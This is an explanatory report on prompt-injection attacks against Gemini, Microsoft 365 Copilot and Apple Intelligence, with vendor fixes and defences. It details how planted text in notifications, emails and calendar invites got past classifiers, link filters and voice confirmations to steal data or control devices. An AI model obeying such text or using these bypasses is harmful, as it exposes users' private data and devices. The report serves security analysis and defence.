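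Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory had also exploited a "yes" to a friendly question, but it relied on a planted conditional instruction, a kind that Gemini refused by the time Yair returned. Yair replaced the condition with a question and an answer, which is how real consent appears in a conversation record.

Nassi and colleagues had estimated that getting past a proper set of protections would take AI expertise, a cluster of specialist processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and perhaps several months. Yair reported his bypass less than eight weeks after Google's statement of 26 June 2025. It consisted of ordinary sentences that he had found by trial and error. His result does not strictly refute the estimate, which assumed some measures that Google had not announced, such as comparing Gemini's behaviour with and without the outside text. But it suggests that blocking a known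 technique is weak evidence of how hard the next one will be to find.

### What the false consent set off

With the combined version, Yair could again operate windows, boilers and lights through Google Home. SafeBreach reports that the attack could also open web addresses, which would let an attacker find a victim's rough location or start a download.

To start a Zoom call, Yair had to get past another new defence. Gemini now checked addresses against Safe Browsing, Google's database of dangerous websites, and refused to open any that it classed as unsafe or did not recognise. It also seemed to refuse addresses with parameters, the extra values that can follow the name of a page, even on a safe site. But he found that Google automatically classed a domain as safe once it had hosted a harmless website for a while, and SafeBreach's own domain qualified.

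Yair set up a link on a safe domain that redirected to an address for opening the Zoom app. Gemini accepted the link and followed the redirect without asking for confirmation. The phone then joined a meeting and streamed the user's video. SafeBreach's article says that Zoom launched "instantly", so it is unclear whether this demonstration also needed a spoken "yes".

For the test, Yair configured the phone to connect to a local server whenever it looked up SafeBreach's domain, so the real SafeBreach website never sent anyone to Zoom. The demonstration shows that Gemini trusted the domain's reputation and did not check where the link finally led. A real attacker would have needed to control a domain with a clean record.

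Yair wrote that he had recovered "almost all" of the outcomes from the calendar study, but SafeBreach's list of results does not include the theft of meeting titles or email subjects. This may be because Google's rule against parameters makes it harder to send data out in a web address, though SafeBreach does not explain the omission.

His team also used false consent to write to Gemini's memory and schedule recurring actions, both of which it had tried and failed to do before. A planted question asked whether Gemini should remember the user's name as "Danny", and when the user said "yes" to something else, Gemini saved the name. The attack that Embrace The Red had documented required an uploaded document, but this one needed only a text message.

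A wrong name is harmless, but the entry stays in Gemini's memory. That memory belongs to the user's account, so an entry planted through a phone could influence later conversations on a computer, tablet or smart speaker. SafeBreach describes this spread as a possibility and does not report testing it. Rehberger had found that Gemini showed a clear on-screen notice when it saved a memory, with a link to the list of saved items. If the notice still appeared in Yair's case, somebody listening in a car would probably have missed it, but they could have found and deleted the entry later.

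In the other demonstration, Gemini created a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 PM. Google launched these scheduled actions for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers and some other qualifying users, so at launch the attack would not have worked on everyone with an Android phone. Users can see and manage their scheduled actions in the settings.

The task reads messages to their owner, which gives the attacker nothing, and SafeBreach describes no step that sends them elsewhere. The more serious consequence may be that Gemini would read new messages every evening without the user asking. Any planted text in those messages would then enter Gemini's context, so the attack would no longer depend on a user request. SafeBreach did not demonstrate this.

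### Google's second fix

Yair reported his findings through Google's reward programme on 17 August 2025. Google began what SafeBreach calls a high-priority effort, and on 14 November it confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the notification attacks and the new form of delayed tool invocation. SafeBreach published the details more than six months later.

Google made the change on its own servers, so users had no update to install. The Hacker News and Jungco (2026), in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, both report that SafeBreach lists no CVE, the public identifier that many software flaws receive, and that there is no evidence of anyone using the technique in a real attack. The "millions" in Jungco's headline refers to people who could have received such a message, since nobody has identified any victims. The lack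 of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a person who heard a false message that seemed to come from a colleague might well blame the colleague or an ordinary scammer.

SafeBreach's summary of Google's message does not mention any change to how Gemini interprets a "yes". If Google left that unchanged, a message that got past the classifier could still try to obtain false consent.

People who don't want to rely on the classifier can stop Gemini from reading notifications. Google's help page explains how to turn off the Google app's notification access in Android's settings. Disconnecting the Utilities app in Gemini's settings also stops Gemini from reading messages in notifications, but it removes functions such as alarms and opening apps.

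Nearly everything known about this case comes from SafeBreach, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in a frightening result. Its wording is sometimes stronger than its evidence. It says that notification attacks can be "reliably executed" but gives no success rates for the new technique. The press reports mostly retell its article. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, for instance, calls the flaw "critical" without citing a rating from Google. However, SafeBreach published videos of its demonstrations, and it says that Google accepted the report and changed its classifier in response. The attacks therefore probably worked as described, at least on the researchers' own equipment. It is much less clear how often they would have worked on other people.

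### Confirmation by voice

After the calendar attacks, Google had relied partly on asking users before Gemini did anything risky. That protects users only if the question they answer is the one the system records. In Yair's attack, planted text steered Gemini as it produced both the real question and the harmless one.

Security researchers already knew that confirmation has limits. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) says that confirmation would prevent many attacks if the user is sufficiently vigilant, but that even a vigilant user may miss a stealthy one, such as data hidden in non-printing characters. Voice makes this worse. A person looking at a screen can at least reread the request, but a driver who hears "are you there?" has no way of finding out about the window, even when paying full attention.

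SafeBreach recommends that developers track every channel between the assistant and the user, including output the user does not perceive. Gemini, for example, could treat a spoken "yes" as an answer only to words the phone had said aloud. That would have stopped the attack that used an unspoken link, but not the one that used a foreign-language question, because Gemini did say that question aloud. To stop both, the question would also have to be in a language the user speaks, with nothing else between it and the answer. Ordinary code could ensure this by producing a fixed question for each risky action, so that planted text could not change the wording.

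The assistant could also require a more specific reply than "yes". *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* reproduces a sample conversation from Amazon's developer documentation in which a user ordering a ride through Alexa says "I approve" as well as "yes". People rarely say "I approve" by accident, so an attacker would find it harder to get those words with an innocent question. Planted text could still make the assistant ask for them under a pretext, so a set phrase would work best with a fixed question.

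Requiring a tap on the screen would make it much clearer what the user had agreed to, but it would end the hands-free use that leads drivers to ask Gemini for their messages. Carmakers face the same problem as they build language models into their voice assistants. *From Intent to Action* (2026) tested language models as the step that decides whether a car should carry out a spoken command, ask for confirmation or leave the action to the driver. Every model sometimes approved a command it should have held back, and errors persisted over which commands needed confirmation. The study did not test planted text, so it does not measure the risk that Yair found, but it suggests that a language model is a poor choice for deciding when to ask the driver, even without an attack.

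## Emails and events that leaked data from Copilot and Gemini

Two published attacks aimed only to steal private data, not to control devices. In one, an email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to send confidential text to a stranger's server. In the other, a calendar invitation caused Gemini to write a summary of private meetings in a place the attacker could read. Victims may never notice this kind of theft because they still have the original data, whereas they can see a light go out or a phone join a video call.

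### How a stranger's email reached Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Only a company's own employees can use it, but in January 2025 researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could steer it by email. They called the flaw EchoLeak and published it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account.

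Copilot answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model responds, the system searches the user's mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal websites, then puts the passages that seem most relevant into the model's context. The search includes emails from strangers, so it can place their text next to internal documents.

The attacker first has to get the email into those search results. These systems often turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, where passages with similar meanings are close together. The system gives the user's question a position too and returns the nearest passages. An email about a single subject has one position, so it would turn up only when the user asked about that subject.

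Aim's answer was a long email that the system would cut into chunks, each with its own position. The email had many short sections with headings on common workplace subjects, such as training new staff or taking leave, and every section repeated the same planted instructions. An employee who asked an ordinary question about leave could therefore bring the attacker's text into the context. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation.

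The team had also considered a subtler approach, swapping some letters for digits. A language model can still read the altered text, but the text's embedding changes. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". The researchers could not target Copilot with this technique because they did not know how its search worked. The plain headings were enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia does not say how often.

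### The safeguards between the email and the attacker

Once in the context, the planted text instructed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information there and attach it to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot could not email the information out because it could not send email on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Aim had to get past several safeguards to make the address work.

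Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for what it calls cross-prompt injection attacks. Aim's email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Business emails often contain instructions to their recipients, so a classifier strict enough to stop this one would probably have blocked a lot of legitimate mail. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic examples to train such classifiers on.

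**Link removal.** Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to indicate links, images and headings. Before showing an answer, Copilot removed links to outside websites. But Microsoft's filter did not recognise a second Markdown link format, which puts the visible words in one place and the address further down, like a footnote. Aim could therefore steal data if the user clicked such a link.

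Markdown's syntax for images is almost the same as for links, and images in the footnote form also got past the filter. With an image, the user did not have to click anything, because the browser requests the image's address, which includes the stolen text, as soon as the answer appears. This works even if the image does not exist.

Copilot's web page had a Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. This is a deterministic control, because ordinary code enforces it whatever the model outputs. The list excluded the attacker's server but included Microsoft's SharePoint and Teams sites, so Aim's researchers searched those sites for a service that would fetch another address on request. SharePoint had one, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Teams had one that required nothing from the victim. Aim made the image's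 address point to Teams, with the attacker's address and the stolen text inside it. When the browser requested the image, Teams contacted the attacker's server and passed on the stolen text.

Copilot normally tells the user which documents it used for an answer. The email included a request, supposedly for compliance reasons, that its recipient never refer to it, and Copilot did not cite it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

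Aim got past the classifier and the link filter by writing text they did not recognise. The browser applied its rule correctly, but the approved list covered whole domains, regardless of what the services on them could do. Yair's Zoom link had exploited the same kind of trust in a domain.

### What EchoLeak put at risk

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context. Ravia lists the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved from the company's mail and files, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Each theft was limited to what Copilot had collected for one conversation, so the attacker could not browse the mailbox. The model chose which of that data was most sensitive. An employee who used Copilot for a salary review would have exposed far more than one who asked about the canteen.

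Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a Unix program that has few rights of its own and uses those of a more powerful program. The fault is an example of Hardy's confused deputy. The new name is meant to help defenders design specific protections, as a precise name for one kind of memory error helped programmers to do. Aim sells a product that guards against scope violations, so it also had a commercial reason to want the category recognised.

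Ravia's claim that EchoLeak did not depend on any specific behaviour by the victim is nearly right. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that Copilot scans email in the background, which suggests that the victim could have done nothing. By Ravia's description, though, Copilot retrieves the email when the user asks a question, and Reddy and Gujral assume an employee who uses Copilot at least occasionally. EchoLeak is still a zero-click attack in the usual sense, because asking an assistant a question is neither a mistake nor unusual. It also required less of the victim than the calendar attacks on Gemini, which needed a second message such as "thanks".

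Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from a production system, but the only known thefts were Aim's own tests. Willison, who had already seen a dozen products leak private data through web addresses, called it "an extended variant" of those attacks in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or file or could take only a restricted set of data, while EchoLeak had neither limitation.

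### Microsoft's fix and the severity scores

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was "on the (very) high side". Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found further problems in May. Gruss attributed part of the delay to how new the flaw was, since it took time to find the right teams and explain it to them. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

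Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence, but did not name the changes. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* adds that Microsoft offers customers a setting that keeps Copilot from processing external emails, and has planned another for emails with a sensitivity label. Both settings make Copilot less useful. Ravia had written that, to his knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, so these settings may have arrived with the fix or after it.

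GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public database entry for EchoLeak, lists severity scores of 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the US National Vulnerability Database, on the standard scale from 0 to 10. Both organizations judged that the attack works over the internet, is simple to carry out, and needs no account and no action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that the flaw reached beyond Copilot into other systems and allowed some tampering with data. The US score reflects only the loss of confidentiality, which fits the published attack better, since Aim demonstrated data theft but no alteration.

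Nobody has reported a real attack using the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes that Microsoft published the flaw only for transparency. Microsoft ran the service, so it was in the best position to look for victims, but outsiders can't check its finding.

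Reddy and Gujral drew up a table of defences and the steps of the EchoLeak attack each would block. In it, labelling outside text helps against the injection but does not prevent the automatic leak, whereas a strict list of allowed image sources does. Copilot already had such a list, so "strict" has to mean that no source on it will fetch an arbitrary address. The table's caption says it is theoretical, and Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, although their paper elsewhere mentions "our tests". They also write that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but the table marks a similar measure as failing against the automatic leak. The text is more persuasive than the table here, because an email that never enters the context can't make Copilot write an image address.

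Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) describes a later attack that stole emails, meeting details, company files and login codes through Copilot's enterprise search after the victim clicked once. The attack combined injected instructions with two well-known types of web flaw, so it too was partly a failure of ordinary web security.

### A leak that used no web address

EchoLeak depended on getting the browser to contact an outside server. Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* describes a theft from Gemini in which the data never left Google Calendar. The security company released its findings on 19 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). The attack ran as follows:

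1. The attacker sends the victim an invitation with instructions in the event's description.
2. The victim asks Gemini a routine question, such as whether they are free on Saturday.
3. Gemini loads the relevant events, including the attacker's, and reads the instructions.
4. Gemini summarises the victim's meetings on a day the attacker has chosen, private ones included.
5. Gemini uses its normal tool for creating events to add a new one called "free", with the summary as its description.
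6. Gemini tells the victim that the slot is free.

The attacker then opens the new event and reads the summary. Miggo says the attacker could see the event in "many enterprise calendar configurations". It doesn't specify which ones, but many workplaces let colleagues open each other's calendar entries unless a meeting is marked private. In such a workplace, the summary would put the contents of private meetings into an event that isn't marked private, which is probably what Miggo means when it says the attack bypassed Calendar's privacy controls.

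The visibility condition limits who could use the attack. A colleague could, and so could an intruder who had taken over a colleague's account. A stranger could have planted the instructions by emailing an invitation to someone with an ordinary personal calendar, but could not have read the result. Miggo's instructions did not ask Gemini to add the attacker as a guest. Doing so might have let a stranger see the event, if the tool allowed it, but Miggo did not report trying this.

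Google Calendar's known-sender option helps little here because colleagues count as known senders. *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) recommends the strictest option, which adds an event only after the user responds to the invitation. That would stop the planted event from being added automatically, though an employee may well accept a plausible meeting request from a colleague.

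### Why blocking links would not have helped

Google had already added several defenses to stop Gemini from leaking data through its answers. Tenable's *The Trifecta*, a report on three other Gemini flaws, found that Gemini filtered images, redirected links through a Google address, cut off suspicious output and sometimes refused to answer. These defenses cover what Gemini shows the user. In the calendar case, Gemini showed the user one harmless sentence but put the private text in the description field of a tool request, and the calendar stored it like any other description.

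The request passed data between Gemini and Google Calendar, as happens whenever someone asks about their schedule. It contained no address that a web traffic filter could block and involved no outside server. The attacker also collected the data through Google Calendar, using permissions they already had.

Miggo says that Google also had a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, and that it missed this one because each instruction was something a user might reasonably ask for, such as summarising meetings or creating an event. Aim's email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way, by resembling a normal request to a colleague.

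User confirmation could have exposed the theft, but only if Gemini had asked before creating the event, and Miggo does not mention it doing so. The planted text named Saturday 19 July, a date that fits 2025, so Miggo probably ran its test within weeks of Google's announcement that it had extended explicit approval to risky operations on Workspace data. A company deciding which operations are risky would naturally think of deleting an event or opening a window. Adding an event to the user's own calendar looks harmless, and the user can easily delete it, but deleting it does not undo the leak once the attacker has read it.

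### The two leaks compared

| | EchoLeak | The Gemini calendar leak |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot about one of many work topics | Asked Gemini about their schedule |
| Data in reach | Everything in Copilot's context, including retrieved mail, files and chats | In the demonstration, one day's meetings |
| How the data left | In an image address that the browser loaded | In the description of a new event |
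| What the attacker needed to collect it | A web server | A view of the victim's calendar |
| Sign left for the victim | At most, a broken link or image | An event called "free" |
| What the vendor changed | Fixed its servers in stages and added filtering | Fixed the flaw, with no published details |
| Severity | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the US database | No score in Miggo's report |
| Known misuse | None | None reported |

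EchoLeak was the more dangerous of the two because any outsider with an employee's email address could have used it, and it reached far more data. But it depended on several steps all working, so Microsoft could stop it by repairing the filter or changing the Teams service, without making the model better at recognising planted instructions.

The calendar leak took fewer steps and exposed less data, but it is harder to fix cleanly because Google can't remove the tool for creating events. People want an assistant that can add a meeting. Miggo says only that Google confirmed and mitigated the problem, so Google may have changed the classifier, added a confirmation step or restricted what the tool accepts. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) gives no further details of the fix. Miggo calls the result a "critical" authorisation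 bypass, but Miggo found the flaw, so its rating carries less weight than an independent score.

### Shared places as a way out

A designer listing the ways an assistant can communicate with the outside world could easily leave out creating an event, because it does not look like sending a message. Any tool can leak data if it writes somewhere an attacker can read, even if it was built for something else. Tenable makes the general point that "every output mechanism becomes a potential exfiltration vector."

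Miggo tested only the calendar, but the method isn't specific to calendars. In an office, an assistant might put the data in a comment on a shared document, a file in a team folder, a task list or a group chat, where the attacker would need only an ordinary member's reading rights. At home, a family calendar or shared shopping list could serve the same purpose. This matters for the threats that Nassi and colleagues took most seriously, such as a spouse or a former friend, who may already share a calendar or photo album with the victim.

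The third element of Willison's lethal trifecta, a way to communicate externally, includes creating events on a company's own calendar. A designer who counts only email and web requests would wrongly conclude that an assistant limited to that calendar cannot leak data. Meta's Rule of Two avoids this mistake because it treats changing things and communicating externally as one property. Under that rule, an assistant that reads strangers' text and private meetings should not be able to create an event without supervision.

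A more precise rule would compare who could already read the source with who can read the destination. Calendar software holds both lists, so ordinary code could compare them without relying on the model's judgement. For example, if Gemini has just read private meetings, the code could mark any event Gemini then creates as private. This would inconvenience people who want to post a summary of their week for the team. The assistant would have to ask them first, showing the full text and who will be able to see it, because "Create an event called 'free'?" would have given the victim no reason to say no.

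## Apple Intelligence, Siri AI and Apple's safeguards

Gemini and Copilot depend on their makers' servers, but Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features Apple announced in June 2024, combines a small language model on the phone or computer with a larger one in Apple's private cloud. The small model is part of the operating system, and other companies' apps can use it. In April 2026, researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, published an attack that made this model output text of their choosing in 76 of 100 tests.

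### The attack on the on-device model

An app cannot run Apple's model directly. It sends text to an interface in the operating system, which returns the model's answer. RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, the technical account of the attack, describes two filters inside that interface. One stops the request if the incoming text contains unsafe content, such as a profanity. The other makes the request fail if the model's answer is unsafe. Apple had published few details, so the researchers inferred this design from the outside, much as Yair did with Google's check on a spoken "yes".

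The researchers considered an app that uses the model to process emails, web pages or PDF files, some of which an attacker has written. The attacker must make the model abandon the app's task, and must also get both the planted instruction and the resulting answer past the filters.

To make the model abandon its task, the researchers used a Neural Exec, a technique that Dario Pasquini, then at RSAC, had devised earlier with two colleagues. It places one string of characters before an instruction and another after it. An optimisation program searches for strings that make the model obey whatever stands between them, and the results look like gibberish to a person. The attacker can change the instruction without repeating the search, and the combination still works in the middle of other people's ordinary text. This would help an attacker whose text reaches the model mixed with passages from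 other documents, as Aim's email did in Copilot.

To get past the filters, they wrote the forbidden sentence backwards, and neither filter recognised it. They also used a control character from Unicode, the standard for encoding text, that makes a screen display the letters after it from right to left. The character exists to help Arabic and similar scripts appear correctly beside English. The model returned the sentence still reversed, and the control character made it readable on screen. An app that removed the character would have shown the sentence backwards.

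The researchers then measured how often this worked. They collected tasks that an app might give the model (converting a text to American spelling, for example), offensive sentences, and paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles. For each test they drew one item from each collection, hid the instruction in the Wikipedia text and called the model through the operating system. This produced a success rate over a known number of attempts, which the calendar and notification studies lack.

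RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple strengthened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. RSAC does not say what Apple changed or report retesting the attack on the new versions. heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* says Apple also changed its cloud servers, which neither of RSAC's two articles mentions.

### What the tests did and did not show

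A test succeeded if the model returned an offensive sentence to the researchers. They called the model directly rather than through Siri or a publicly available app, and they took no personal data.

RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, a version for general readers, goes further, suggesting that an attacker might reach health data through the fitness app SmartGym or family videos through the video editor VLLO. Lautier's *Apple Intelligence* passes on a warning that the method could create fake contacts. These are predictions, and neither of RSAC's articles describes an experiment that created a contact or opened an app's data. Whether they come true depends on what each developer lets the model do. An attacker can falsify the summary in an app that only displays one, but may also be able to change records if the app gives the model tools for doing so.

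RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than a million people were using apps that could expose them to the attack. The researchers counted App Store reviews for the apps that Apple had named as using its model, assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review, and estimated how many downloads were recent enough to include the model. The tenfold range comes mostly from the assumption about reviews. The number of people at risk was probably lower, because the estimate includes apps that never give the model text from outsiders, such as a fitness app that gives it only the owner's workouts. RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used the attack in the real world.

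The researchers needed the reversed text because they wanted output that Apple's filters would block. Asking an assistant to open a link or delete a photo is not offensive, so a filter for offensive content may not block it, and the Neural Exec alone might be enough. The Neural Exec's own success rate was probably above 76%, since the full attack also had to get past the filters, but RSAC gives no separate figure and did not test requests to tools.

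### Why a local model still follows planted text

Running a model on the phone keeps the owner's data off the company's servers, where a breach could expose it, but does not prevent prompt injection. A malicious email is already on the phone when the model reads it, and private data can leave through any tool that sends a message or opens a web address. According to Scientific American, encryption protects data in storage and in transit but cannot stop an assistant from misusing its access.

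The same applies to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too complex for the phone. Apple says that they retain no user data and that outside researchers can inspect them. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually* says there is probably no need to panic, because Apple can't read users' emails. Keeping emails private from Apple doesn't prevent prompt injection, where the danger comes from whoever wrote the email.

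Running locally may make the model easier to attack, because a model on a phone has to be small, and heise notes that experts generally consider weaker models more vulnerable. NowSecure (2026), a company that sells security testing for mobile apps, rates the on-device model a lower risk for data theft but says it is still open to instructions hidden in local content.

RSAC's 76% figure is weak evidence about the current Siri, however, because the researchers tested the previous operating system's on-device model, which Apple has since rebuilt. The new Siri also passes harder requests to larger models, which nobody tested.

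### What Siri AI can reach

Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 with a new version of its assistant, called Siri AI. According to SlashGear, it can draw on messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and interpret the camera's view. Apple has also merged Siri with Spotlight, the phone's search function, according to *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Pulling down on the screen to find an app now invokes Siri as well.

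Apple first announced an assistant of this kind in 2024 and then delayed it. In March 2025 it said only that the work would take longer than expected. Willison (2025) had a hunch that the reason was security, because such an assistant would be so exposed to prompt injection. Apple has not confirmed this.

Test versions of iOS 27.3 expand what Siri can do. ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026) lists the Apple apps in which Siri can act, including Mail, Messages, Calendar, Files, Photos, Safari and Shortcuts. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 Beta 2 With Smarter Siri AI* reports that Siri can, among other things, rename files, edit pictures, unsubscribe from mailing lists and create calendar events with invitees. It can also answer questions about health data if the user gives permission.

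Two of these additions are especially relevant to prompt injection. Siri can now read an entire web page in Safari, including parts that are off screen, so a stranger's instructions could enter its context before the user has scrolled down to them. Siri's ability to create events with invitees could also leak private data, because planted text might make it add the attacker as a guest. Miggo did not report trying this variant on Gemini, and nobody has reported trying it on Siri. Apple may require confirmation before an invitation goes out.

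Siri AI so far seems to lack one of Gemini's weaknesses. RBC-Ukraine's *Масштабний збій Siri в iOS 27*, citing Macworld, says that Siri keeps no long-term memory of earlier conversations. An attacker would therefore have no saved facts to poison, whereas Rehberger and Yair were able to poison Gemini's.

Much of this had not reached the public by the start of December 2026:

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
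| Siri AI on iPhone 15 Pro and later models | Public since 14 September, still labelled a beta |
| Wider actions in Apple's apps, health data and whole web pages | In test versions of iOS 27.3, with public release expected in December |
| Other companies' apps, through the new developer preview | Developers can test them, and App Store submissions open in spring |
| Siri AI on the HomePod mini 2 speaker | In a test version since 30 November |
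| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union | Not available |

Apple initially put everyone who wanted Siri AI on a waiting list. Chawake (2026), in *iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI*, reported on 6 November that Apple had dropped the requirement, though TecnoAndroid's *Siri AI su iOS 27* notes that a queue can still form at busy times. People are therefore waiting for the newer actions, not the assistant itself. ETV Bharat describes the actions in Apple's own apps as already present, but International Business Times Australia reports that they missed the September release. Yeni Şafak's *Apple, iOS 27.3 beta 3'ü yayınladı* gives the dates for iOS 27.3, and Multiplayer.it's *Disponibile la beta 3 di iOS 27.3* confirms that European iPhones still lack Siri AI.

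Apple blames the European delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. According to Scientific American, Apple argues that the law would require it to give rival assistants the same deep access to user data. Apple thus treats this access as dangerous when other companies have it. But an honest program can still be a confused deputy, so the danger remains even if the assistant's maker is trustworthy.

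### Apple's advice to developers

Apple devoted session 347 of its June 2026 developer conference to prompt injection. *Secure your app* (2026) called defence against it "an active research area" and advised developers to work out how exposed their app is and to limit the damage from an attack. It also said that Apple had used some of the same protections in Siri AI, but not which ones.

Their example was Loose Leaf, an invented social network for tea drinkers with an agent that organises tea parties. The agent checks the user's calendar for a date, picks friends to invite, chooses teas from their profiles and orders them.

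The presenters distinguished two effects of a planted instruction. In data poisoning, the assistant performs the action the user wanted but with values the attacker chose, such as sending the attacker a message meant for the user's mother. In action poisoning, the attacker chooses the action itself, such as opening a malicious web page when the user asked for an email summary. Asking the user to confirm catches action poisoning more easily, because a question about opening a web page would surprise someone who had asked for a summary, while someone who had asked to send a message would expect a question about sending one.

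The presenters recommended threat modelling, which means listing what an attacker could write and what that could cause. Loose Leaf's agent reads its developer's instructions, the user's request, past orders, stored recipes, the calendar and a feed of friends' posts. The presenters marked the calendar and the feed as untrusted, but not the stored recipes, although Loose Leaf lets people send each other recipes. If a user can save a friend's recipe, its text could also contain instructions.

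They then assessed what each action could do:

- Ordering tea can cost the user money.
- Posting to the public feed can reveal private information.
- Deleting a photo loses data, especially if the user can't undo it.
- Setting a brewing timer looks harmless, but its label can hold text that the model reads later.

The presenters also widened the last element of Willison's lethal trifecta to cover any action with side effects, which brings the trifecta close to Meta's Rule of Two.

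They recommended deterministic controls as the baseline protection, with measures that depend on the model's behaviour added on top. Developers can audit deterministic controls and reason about what they guarantee. Developers building agents with Apple's Foundation Models framework can add both kinds of protection at two points in the agent's loop.

At the first point, just before the model receives its context, the app's code can rewrite the transcript, the running record of the conversation and tool results. It can replace personal details with a placeholder so that the model cannot leak them, but only if it recognises them. The code can also put markers around a stranger's text to label it as untrusted, though the presenters warned that an attacker could write text that cancels the markers' effect.

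These changes apply to only one call to the model. The original text stays in the record, so the code must reapply them each time the loop calls the model. If a developer cleaned only the opening request, personal details from later tool results would still reach the model.

The other point comes after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. The framework guarantees that a developer's check will run there for every tool call. In the presenters' example, the check acts only on the tool that orders tea. It asks the user, and if the user declines, the code raises an error and the order never happens. Planted text can influence which tool the model requests, but it can't make the framework skip the check.

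### One action, from request to deletion

A developer who wants Siri to use an app's functions describes them through a second framework, App Intents. Each standard function, such as deleting photos, follows a template that Apple calls a schema. For every schema, Apple has listed the possible side effects and set a rule on whether the device must be unlocked. An app that adopts the schema inherits both.

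Suppose that Loose Leaf's developers have done this for deleting photos. The checks then fall as follows when a stranger's text tries to use the function:

1. The user asks Siri about some content in the app. The content includes a post with instructions to delete the user's photos.
2. The post enters the model's context. If Loose Leaf's own agent had fetched it, the developer's code could have marked it as untrusted here. The presenters did not describe what Siri does with such text at this point.
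3. Siri's model follows the planted text and requests the deletion.
4. The operating system assesses the risk before the app's code runs. It combines the schema's record, which classes deletion as destructive, with the current state of the system.
5. If the risk is high, the user has to confirm. A refusal means that the deletion code never runs.
6. If the schema requires an unlocked device, a locked phone will not delete anything until its owner unlocks it.
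7. The app deletes the photos. After this point only an undo function or a backup can help.

Apple doesn't specify whether step 5 or step 6 comes first. Both come after the model has followed the attacker's instructions, and the protection is designed to work even then.

The unlocking rule mainly protects against someone who picks up another person's phone and talks to Siri. It would also have hampered Yair's attack on a driver if the phone was locked and the action he wanted required unlocking. It doesn't help if the phone is already unlocked, such as when it is showing a map.

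Developers can make a schema's unlocking rule stricter but not weaker, because Apple's tools will not build an app that weakens it. For functions designed without one of Apple's schemas, the developer has to set the rule by hand, as NowSecure notes. NowSecure overstates the danger when it says that anything an app exposes to Siri will run from the lock screen unless the developer explicitly requires unlocking, because that applies only to functions without a schema.

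### What a confirmation can miss

The presenters used the brewing timer as an example of a risk that is easy to overlook. Planted text makes the model set a timer and write instructions into its label. When the user later asks which timers are running, the label brings those instructions into a new, clean conversation. The effect is much like poisoning Gemini's memory, although Siri AI has no such memory. Asking the user to confirm every timer would be tiresome, so the system considers the current circumstances before deciding whether to ask.

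Outsiders can't check how well the system decides when to ask for confirmation. Apple has not published the risk level of each schema or explained what counts as the state of the system, and the presenters did not specify whether ordinary code or a model assesses the risk. They said the system is "more likely" to ask about risky actions, but did not promise that it always will. Apple says in *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an answer on its developer forum, that developers can also set confirmations themselves, so a developer with a dangerous function need not rely on Apple's assessment.

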